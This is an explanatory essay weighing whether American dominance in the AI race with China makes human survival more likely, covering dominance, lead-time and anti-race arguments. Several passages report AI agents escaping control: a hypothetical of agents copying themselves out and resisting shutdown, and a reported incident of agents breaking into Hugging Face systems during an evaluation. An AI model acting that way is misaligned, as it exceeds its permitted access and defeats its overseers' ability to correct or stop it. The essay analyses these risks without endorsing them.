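# Does winning the AI race make human survival more likely? The arguments for American dominance and the case against racing

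## Background: the rivalry, the risks and the claim in dispute

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and many American officials, investors and AI developers describe the rivalry as a race that America has to win. Some give economic or military reasons. Others make a larger claim, the one in dispute here: humanity is more likely to survive the arrival of very advanced AI if the United States stays ahead of China in building it, or wins outright. President Donald Trump came close to this claim in September 2026, when he argued that winning would help address the technology's risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). Critics reply that the race itself is a large part of the danger. They argue that haste leaves less time to make AI safe, and that two nuclear powers that each fear the other's victory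 may end up at war.

### What the two countries are building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that ASI might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Forecasts have since moved quickly to earlier dates, and a few people think AGI is already here.

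The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI that can do AI research would speed up the development of better AI, which would then speed it up further. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion, and it is the main reason anyone cares about a lead of a few months. A lead, in this debate, is how far one side is ahead, in months of capability or in computing power. If the loop runs fast enough, a small early lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything, and that this takes time.

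The pace of AI development depends largely on compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, the most capable models of the day. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House figure that the United States has 74% of the world's compute. This is why export controls, the American and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, have appeal.

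AI abilities can also spread without anyone transferring any chips. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers, which cheaply copies some of the first model's abilities. Open-weight models spread even more simply, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt the model. Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Kumari notes that this exceeded the American share.

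### Four dangers

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because training on large amounts of data shapes a modern system's behaviour, rather than developers writing its aims into it line by line. Developers then test the result. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, told interviewers that companies were building a mind "without understanding what it wants, or thinks".

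Loss of control happens if alignment fails in a system too capable to stop. For example, a company might hand its research over to thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that training has left with an aim nobody chose, such as getting a high score by any means available. The agents could copy themselves onto outside computers before anyone noticed, and then resist attempts to switch them off. Part of this has a precedent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, which Kumari counts among the reasons for stronger safeguards. People regained control that time, but the fear is that they won't be able to in a later case.

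AI could lead to war between great powers even if it always obeys its operators. Suppose a government believes that its rival's AI will soon be able to find all of its missile submarines and mobile launchers, which would leave it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. That government would have a reason to fire early in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a state quick to launch.

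In misuse, by contrast, the AI does exactly what a malicious user wants. The standard example is a terrorist group or state using an AI model to help design a new biological weapon.

The remaining danger is permanent tyranny, which a Chinese or American government, or a company, could impose. A government could use AI to watch every citizen and could replace its soldiers and police with machines that always obey orders. Revolts and mutinies have ended many dictatorships, but neither would work against this one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes with China in mind that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres, train the models and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.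 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also warns against one person or company having too much power.

### Survival and freedom

Three of these dangers could, at the extreme, kill everyone. Tyranny on its own leaves people alive but unfree. Writers on existential risk often group extinction and tyranny together as catastrophes from which humanity never recovers. That is reasonable for some purposes, but it makes the disputed claim harder to judge, because someone can show that an American victory would leave the world freer without showing that it would make human survival more likely.

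Thea Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, defended the American chip controls of 2022 by saying that China was using its supercomputing to track and surveil its own citizens and to fuel its military modernization. If she was right about surveillance, and a victorious China would export the same system everywhere, that is a serious reason to want America to win. But it concerns freedom rather than survival, since people under surveillance are still alive. An argument about survival needs a further premise, for instance that Chinese developers would take greater risks with safety, or that American developers would use a lead to take fewer. Those premises may be true, but they need separate evidence.

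The two questions can even pull in opposite directions. The chance that humanity ends up alive and free is the chance that it survives, multiplied by the chance that it is free given that it survives:

$P(\text{alive and free}) = P(\text{alive}) \times P(\text{free} \mid \text{alive})$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a race humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 60% chance of being free. The chance of a free future is then 54%. Suppose also that racing and winning lowers the chance of survival to 80% but raises the chance of freedom among survivors to 90%. The chance of a free future rises to 72%, but the chance of extinction doubles from 10% to 20%. Someone who cares most about living in freedom would race, while someone who cares most about humanity surviving at all would not, even if both accept the same figures. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold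 Aschenbrenner treats survival and freedom as a single question when he writes in an essay of "the free world's very survival".

### How AI became a race

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article that also argues that technology companies did much to spread the story. The main steps since then:

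- July 2017: China's State Council published a plan to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI and to make the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) it also asks for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development.
- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, to develop and maintain supercomputers and to manufacture advanced semiconductors. The reasons it gave, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), were China's advanced weapons, its military decision-making and its human rights abuses.
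- November 2024: the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a government programme to get to AGI first.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model R1 on the day Trump returned to office. Transformer reports that the release prompted fresh calls for deregulation.
- July 2025: the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with the statement that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, dates its release to 23 July.
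- September 2026: Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Trump refused on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

People on both sides still cite the Commission's recommendation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists it first among the ten that the commissioners thought most important, and all 12 members, appointees of both parties, voted for the report. The commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would provide the funding. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the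 top grade in the system that moves defence orders ahead of other customers' orders.

Neither action concerns safety. The definition of AGI is also odd. The commissioners described systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but added that these would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is much closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the usual sense, so on a literal reading they asked for a race to something that nobody yet knows how to control. A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected on the day of publication that the call rested on "threadbare evidence". The call was less unusual politically. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of the commissioners, described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China.

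By September 2026 the dispute had reached the AI industry itself. Amodei warned on 12 September that within six to twelve months AI could be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He proposed pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Trump called the alarm "a hoax". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown. The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission. In Congress the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson,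 wanted "some guardrails" but did not want America to lose its edge over China, while Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, wanted action to slow the pace. Superville and Tang found that neither offered concrete steps.

### The four positions

The dominance argument holds that American victory in AI raises humanity's chance of survival. Dominance here means a lead so large that rivals cannot resist the leader's will. Trump set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in the preamble to the 2025 plan, as quoted by Harvard Kennedy School. Aschenbrenner and the investor Marc Andreessen broadly belong to this camp. But many people who want American victory never tie it to survival. The White House, for example, lists the benefits of winning as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

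Amodei and Anthropic are the best-known proponents of the lead-time argument, which holds that a lead is valuable because the leader can use it to go slower and more safely. Like the dominance camp, they want to keep China behind, and they support strict export controls, but they differ from Trump on what the lead is for. Amodei thinks the size of the lead also limits how much American companies can slow down, because Chinese projects would move ahead if the companies gave up more time than their lead.

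The competition argument has fewer supporters, most of them academics. They think rivalry itself makes the outcome safer, whoever ends up ahead. The political scientist Sarah Kreps has defended a version of this argument in an essay on how faster AGI development could make relations between nuclear powers more stable.

The case against racing, which opposes all of these, is that the race adds more risk than winning it could remove. Rendall and colleagues hold this view, as do a number of other philosophers and AI safety researchers. Coxon, who is on the same side, appeals for the United States and China to slow down together. Rendall and colleagues, however, want the United States to put safety first on its own, without waiting for China, as well as through cooperation.

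## The argument that American dominance makes survival more likely

People who argue for American dominance say that the alternative is worse. To show that dominance makes human survival more likely, they need at least six premises, which they rarely set out in full. Mateusz, who wrote a critique of the argument at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, observes that the debate usually covers only whether to race, while the other steps are assumed. He separates four theses, but six premises are more useful here because survival also depends on what is lost by hurrying and on what the winner does afterwards.

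### The six premises

1. Superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014. Billions of automated scientists would work on weapons day and night, and the owner's forces would soon outclass everyone else's.
2. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever America does. If America holds back, the world still gets superintelligence, with a different owner.
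3. A Chinese victory would be worse than an American one. The Chinese Communist Party might use its AI to make its rule permanent and extend it abroad, or it might take less care than American developers would and lose control of the AI.
4. American policy can settle who is first. The government can withhold chips from China, clear the way for data centres and power plants, protect the laboratories from spies, or pay for a crash programme.
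5. The risk that America adds by hurrying is smaller than the risk it removes by winning. Holders of the view can admit that a race costs some safety, as long as losing would cost more.
6. The winner can stop others from building dangerous AI, which ends the race. Otherwise some other country, or a terrorist group, could still build an unsafe system years after America had built a safe one.

The claims about military advantage, inevitability and American policy are about power, and someone could accept all of them without having a view on survival or freedom. The claims about the risks of hurrying and about stopping other builders bear mainly on survival. The claim about a Chinese victory concerns freedom where it is about tyranny and survival where it is about carelessness.

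Some simple accounting shows how much depends on the carelessness half. Let $p_0$ be the chance that America gets there first without hurrying, and $p_1$ the chance if it hurries. Let $a$ be the chance that extinction follows an American victory and $c$ the chance that it follows a Chinese one. Suppose hurrying adds $h$ to the risk whoever wins, because both sides go faster. Then hurrying improves humanity's chance of survival only if

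$(p_1 - p_0)(c - a) > h$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hurrying raises America's chance of winning from 60% to 80%, and that the chance of extinction is 30% if China wins and 20% if America wins. The higher chance of an American victory then reduces the risk of extinction by 0.2 × 0.1, or two percentage points, so hurrying makes survival more likely only if it adds less risk than that. If the two countries' developers are equally careful, the reduction is zero and any added risk makes survival less likely.

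If $a$ and $c$ instead stand for the chance of either extinction or permanent tyranny, and are set at 30% and 90%, hurrying is justified even if it adds up to twelve percentage points of risk. So someone who fears Chinese rule much more than Chinese carelessness can have a strong reason to race, but that reason is mostly about freedom. The value of $a$ depends on the premise about stopping others, because an American victory is much less safe if other countries can go on to build whatever they like.

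### "The Free World Must Prevail"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay a useful synthesis of conversations at the top of Silicon Valley, but warned that it relied on a lot of speculation and projection.

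The chapter's military case starts from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, one year would bring ten or more years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's in 1991.

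Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would defeat those too. In his account, better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He sketches these possibilities without estimating their cost, and he grants that unknown scientific limits and other frictions could slow things down.

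Another objection is that a country can win a war and still fail to impose its will afterwards. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later Iraq war, which America fought with far superior forces without getting the political outcome it wanted. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead wins battles, but in 1991 the coalition only had to push an army out of Kuwait. Stopping others from building dangerous AI would be a much larger job, because America would have to know what happens inside data centres all over the world and be able to shut them down.

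Aschenbrenner then suggests that an even shorter lead could be enough for America. If AI starts improving itself very quickly, systems could go from about as capable as people to far more capable within a few months. The country with the better systems might not need to build a new army. It could shut down its rival's forces by hacking, threaten enemy leaders and their families with small swarms of drones, or release a disease and withhold the cure. This claim depends on a rapid intelligence explosion and on early systems being good enough at those particular tasks, and he presents it as plausible rather than likely.

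This argument is urgent only if China can compete. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that it could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its technology. China could already make chips that cost perhaps two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought American security was so weak that China could steal the key algorithms or the weights of a finished model. His most pressing demand was therefore that the laboratories secure their secrets, because otherwise they would leak the key breakthroughs over the next 12 to 24 months.

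He also expected the Chinese leadership to "wake up" to AGI as it watched capabilities leap, American revenues soar and trillion-dollar computing clusters go up. This weakens the premise that a Chinese sprint is inevitable. If American progress alerts the Chinese government, then China's effort depends partly on what America does, and an American sprint could cause the Chinese sprint used to justify it.

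The chapter's survival argument is mostly about close contests. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control their systems. A country two years ahead could take that time, but one only two months ahead would "almost certainly race, no holds barred". In a close race, both sides would also be repeatedly inventing weapons that upset nuclear deterrence. Even a narrow American win would probably be a pyrrhic victory.

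This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim. A lead of a few months might be enough to win, but by his account it isn't enough to win safely. On this view, policies that turn a narrow Chinese lead into a narrow American one would do little for survival, although they could do a great deal for freedom. The essay supports a large lead, which is harder to get, and leaders might not use it to improve safety.

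Aschenbrenner calls it fanciful to hope that the US and China will sign a treaty to slow down. He argues that any two governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good, so each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. A small secret lead in AI could be decisive. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when both superpowers kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much from a secret crash programme.

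He proposes instead that once it is clear America will win, it should offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety norms and a ban on spreading dangerous AI. He thinks they would agree because they could no longer hope to win. He cites the precedent of nuclear non-proliferation, in which America offered help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for restraint, and describes it as the only path that has been shown to work.

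The precedent is weaker than he suggests. America had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 but didn't use it to stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. The two superpowers negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together, as rivals of roughly equal strength, so it is at least as good an example of rivals cooperating as of a winner dictating terms.

Timing is also a problem. Aschenbrenner warns in a footnote that a country about to lose has a strong incentive to disable its rival's computing clusters before the gap becomes permanent. The offer has to reach China when its defeat looks certain but it can still do something about it, and China has to believe that America will keep its promises once it has nothing left to fear.

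### Why a tyranny might never end

Aschenbrenner's other main reason for wanting America to win is freedom, and it is probably the most persuasive part of the case. Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and machines that always obey would end that dependence.

*Situational Awareness* adds near-perfect lie detection to the robot police and mass surveillance, so that conspirators could not find one another. It also predicts that robots will automate labour, in which case a general strike would have little effect.

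Foreign armies have also ended dictatorships, such as Nazi Germany's. But a regime with a decisive strategic advantage would have no foreign army to fear, so the argument from permanence depends on the premise about military power. Rulers also die, and their successors often change course. The chapter has little on succession, though it refers to "value lock-in", the idea that whoever controls superintelligence could fix one set of values indefinitely. Obedient machines could in principle keep enforcing a ruler's plan after the ruler's death.

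A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime would have a 99% chance of lasting a century and about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. These numbers are also invented, to illustrate how AI could turn tyranny from a disaster that people eventually recover from into a permanent one.

One limit of the argument is that it assumes AI will obey whoever controls it. A robot army that doesn't obey a ruler can't keep him in power, so permanent tyranny is a danger only if someone has solved alignment well enough to rely on it. If haste makes alignment less likely, racing replaces some of the risk of tyranny with a risk of extinction.

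The argument also applies to any ruler, including an American one, as Aschenbrenner recognizes. He doesn't claim to know which values are right, so he prefers democracy for its ability to correct mistakes. He also writes that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it. He trusts the American constitutional tradition to do better, but whether it would needs separate examination.

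On China in particular, he cites the Communist Party's mass detention of Uyghurs, suppression of Hong Kong, censorship, surveillance and threats against Taiwan. He admits he does not know what the Party intends. This record supports the fear of tyranny, at least for people already under Chinese rule, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Chinese engineers would be careless. On that point the chapter offers little more than the claim that China could get through the intelligence explosion faster if it were willing to take less care.

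### What others have added since 2024

A few months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy," which he credited to a draft from RAND, an American think tank. As Transformer describes it, a group of allied countries would build AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals, then offer authoritarian countries access to AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military. This demands much more than Aschenbrenner's offer, which promised non-interference. Accepting Amodei's terms would require the Chinese Communist Party to give up its rule, so it would have more reason to fight or sabotage before it lost. Mateusz still treats the strategy as an exception, because most advocates of racing never explain how America would turn a lead into lasting safety.

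Mateusz himself added a distinction that the original argument lacks. An AI system could be capable enough to destabilise or take over civilisation and still be useless for reordering the world in America's favour. In that case the premise about decisive advantage would be false but the danger would be real, and both countries would have taken the risk of racing for an advantage that doesn't exist. Bauschard, an American writer on AI and education, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. Someone who holds the strong version of the first premise needs to answer this question, since the more powerful the system, the harder it should be to keep the added risk of hurrying small.

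After the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invested in energy, chips and data centres. An opinion piece in la diaria, *La nueva Guerra Fría y la impunidad de las élites tecnológicas*, puts the fund at $45 billion before it collapsed at the end of July 2026. The piece attributes the collapse to a cheap open model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI that beat closed American models on some benchmarks and drove down AI shares.

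The investment loss bears on a forecast that matters to the essay, though it doesn't refute the essay. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a June 2026 scorecard that borrows the essay's title, grades eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong (that open models would fade), and the rest open or too early to call. It discloses that AI probably wrote more than 30% of its text, so the grades deserve some caution. The miss is still hard to dispute, and it weakens the case for American dominance in two ways. If strong models circulate freely, American policy has less power to settle who is first, and a winner will struggle to stop others from building on those models. In a comment on *How did Leo do* (2026), an earlier review with analysis by Claude, one reader thought the predictions had held up well except perhaps the one about a race with China.

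RAND has since published a strategy that includes survival as a goal. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it as saying that the United States should secure its geopolitical advantage and also "ensure humanity's survival with agency" through the arrival of superintelligence. Because nobody knows how the next phase will go, RAND recommends keeping options open by spending on AI safety, ways to verify possible agreements, insight into foreign AI systems and emergency plans. This is much more cautious than a sprint for dominance, since RAND is unsure that a race is inevitable and recommends spending to keep agreement possible.

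### The case as officials make it

Politicians and investors usually make a shorter argument. Transformer quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" while the West does not. As a claim about survival, this holds only if Chinese dominance is more likely than loss of control to kill people, or to lead to something that does. It is much easier to defend as a claim about freedom and Western power.

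Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said nearly the same thing for the government, as *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported in June. On 8 September 2026 he went further, telling an event in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He was describing the defeat of the United States, which people could survive, though his words sound like a prediction of extinction. In explaining the remark, he indicated that America's large defence budget would fail to protect the country if China pulled away, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

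Bessent also claimed that the race is inevitable. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." He gave no evidence there of what China would do if America offered to pause too. The immediate target of his September remarks seems to have been Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued similarly in August that obstacles to data centres and energy supply put American dominance over China at risk. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) calls the story a convenient shield for the industry. The argument may still be true, but people who want planning permission for data centres don't need to claim that American dominance makes human survival more likely.

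Trump's own case is about coming first. Axios' *Trump on AI* (2025) reports that he promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI. MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), a report in a Russian newspaper, says he told a White House event in late September 2026 that the race would have a winner and a loser and that there could be no second place. This is the premise of the decisive advantage argument, stated without the reasoning behind it.

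His closest argument to one about survival suggests that winning would help to address AI's risks. But Superville and Tang also quote him dismissing the warnings as "things that won't happen". If he is right, hurrying adds no risk, so the premise about the risk of hurrying is trivially true and his argument for winning as a matter of national power gets stronger. But the argument that winning helps humanity survive gets weaker, because there would be no loss of control for victory to prevent, and the argument would have to rest on war or Chinese misuse alone.

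In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House likewise reasons that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest to the space race. That comparison fits a struggle for prestige and markets better than one in which losing is fatal, since the Soviet Union lasted another 22 years after losing the race to the Moon. Sacks defended the plan by saying that America must win to remain the leading economic and military power. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, cites him and a November 2025 executive order that compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

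The plan promises to prevent the theft and misuse of American AI and to watch for unforeseen risks, and it has sections on controlling AI systems and on biosecurity. But its introduction doesn't give any of this as a reason for winning. One of its policies also works against the argument's last premise. The White House wants American developers to publish open-weight models, partly for their "geostrategic value", since they could become global standards. Developers cannot take back weights they have published, so a winner who later wanted to stop others from building dangerous AI would have to deal with everyone who had kept a copy.

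## The argument that a lead buys time for safety

The lead-time argument depends on America being far enough ahead that its developers can stop and check their work without losing first place. It doesn't depend on the most ambitious parts of the dominance argument, that superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons and that China would accept American terms. On this view, a lead improves safety only if developers give up some of it to do that checking.

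Supporters of this argument still have to show that extra months would make AI safer, and that whoever holds the lead would use the months for that purpose.

### How a lead becomes time

Suppose an American company has trained a new model and wants six more months to test it before going further. If its closest Chinese rival is 12 months behind, the company can wait and still be six months ahead at the end. If the rival is only two months behind, the same wait leaves the company four months behind. In general, if the rival keeps going at its own pace, a leader that is $L$ months ahead and delays by $d$ months ends up with a lead of

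$L - d$

Amodei gave almost the same example in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. He suggested that with a two-year lead, America could perhaps spend six months making sure its systems were safe. If the two countries were even, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate everyone else.

Amodei saw two ways to get the lead. America can speed up, but the faster it goes, the less time its developers have to be careful. Or it can hold China back by refusing to sell it chips, which widens the gap without making American developers hurry. This is why export controls are central to the lead-time argument. He was tentative about the plan and said it might turn out to be futile.

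*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers at each stage need enough time to make sure that the next systems they build won't destroy humanity, even if AI does most of the alignment work. Amodei thinks extra time is more valuable now than in 2023, when some people called for a pause, because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a leader should save most of its lead until its models are close to being dangerous, although it would have to recognise when they were.

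The calculation above leaves out the other American companies. A developer 12 months ahead of China might be only one month ahead of its nearest American competitor, and would then fall behind that competitor if it alone waited six months. America can use a national lead for safety only if all its leading developers slow down together. Amodei answered in the interview that a single law can bind every American company, whereas no authority can bind both America and China. His version of the argument therefore needs domestic regulation as well as export controls, and the White House has been much more interested in winning the race than in regulating AI.

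What the company delays also matters. If it withholds a finished model from the public for six months but keeps training the next one, testers get time to look for misuse risks and the company's internal lead stays at 12 months. But loss of control can start inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in did, before any customer is involved. To reduce that danger, the company has to delay training or its own use of the model, which uses up its lead.

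### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two ways the AI contest between America and China could stand in 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In one, the American government has tightened its chip controls and disrupted the distillation of American models, which are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the gap is growing. In the other, the loopholes have stayed open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then makes up for its slightly weaker models by putting AI to use faster at home and selling cheap systems abroad. Anthropic thinks that America can still choose the first world, mainly because Chinese developers are short of chips, but that the opportunity may not last.

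Most of the paper is about repression and military power. Its safety argument is that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner, with less testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. The effect on regulation is easy to believe, because the Speaker of the House worried about America losing its edge even when it was ahead.

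Anthropic's evidence for the first effect is weaker. It points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. This may show that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, but it doesn't show that close competition makes developers careless. To show that, one would have to compare the same developers when they were comfortably ahead and when they were under pressure. American companies would also still compete with one another, however far behind China was.

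Nobody slows down in Anthropic's favourable scenario. American companies release much more capable models in 2028, China gets similar ones in 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules and norms. Anthropic asks the US government to close gaps in the chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. These measures would help to build or keep a lead, but none would require anyone to use that lead to slow down. Anthropic also rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects an ongoing contest for advantage. If the contest never ends, there is never an obvious time for America to slow down and let its lead shrink.

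The following month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei supplied some of what was missing. He called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to be able to block the release of any that pose unacceptable risks.

Anthropic also claims that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage in capabilities. An advantage would give America things to offer that China would have reasons to want. But a country two years behind also has a strong reason to refuse any limit that would keep it behind, and Anthropic doesn't give an example of a rival accepting one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues the opposite, that American efforts to slow Chinese companies risk conflict and upend progress towards a global safety framework. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued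 in September 2026 for testing whether China would discuss moderating the speed of AI development, despite the lack of trust between the two countries.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Tougher action on distillation would protect its Claude models from cheap imitations, and export promotion would bring it customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about Amodei's later proposal to slow the whole industry, which came when Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. The leading company loses less than the others from an agreement to slow down. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims against independent evidence, especially about the size of the lead, but it doesn't make the mechanism wrong.

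### How Amodei's position changed

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy that used the lead mainly for bargaining. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he argued that if China could get millions of chips, it might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes him as saying that if China could not get them, the world would be unipolar, at least temporarily. This is close to the dominance argument. The example of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety comes from an interview he gave soon afterwards.

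By January 2026, in "The Adolescence of Technology", buying time had become a main purpose of the lead. The essay argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped. It saw room only for a slight moderation, in which democracies would deny China chips for a few years, then use the buffer to build AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed about export controls but thought that such an adversarial framing would not lead to good outcomes. He read the essay as a commitment to keep racing.

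In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. In the essay, Amodei also estimates that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

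The lead-time argument is hard to keep separate from the dominance argument. A two-year lead would let America slow down comfortably, but by Amodei's estimate it would also put America well on the way to overwhelming military superiority. Chinese leaders could not easily tell whether America wanted the lead so that it could slow down or so that it could gain that superiority.

His position on slowing down changed in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could act together on aims that nobody gave it. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed three steps:

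1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
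3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the essay, Amodei also limits any slowdown by the democracies alone to the size of their lead, which is the $L - d$ rule again. He gives two reasons for not going further in a passage on China that Bauschard quotes and discusses. Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and even if they avoided disaster, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

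The first reason is about survival, but it fits badly with the rest of the essay, where Amodei writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American companies are only somewhat more careful than Chinese ones, the survival case for staying ahead is modest. The second reason doesn't depend on who is more careful, but it is mostly about freedom and power.

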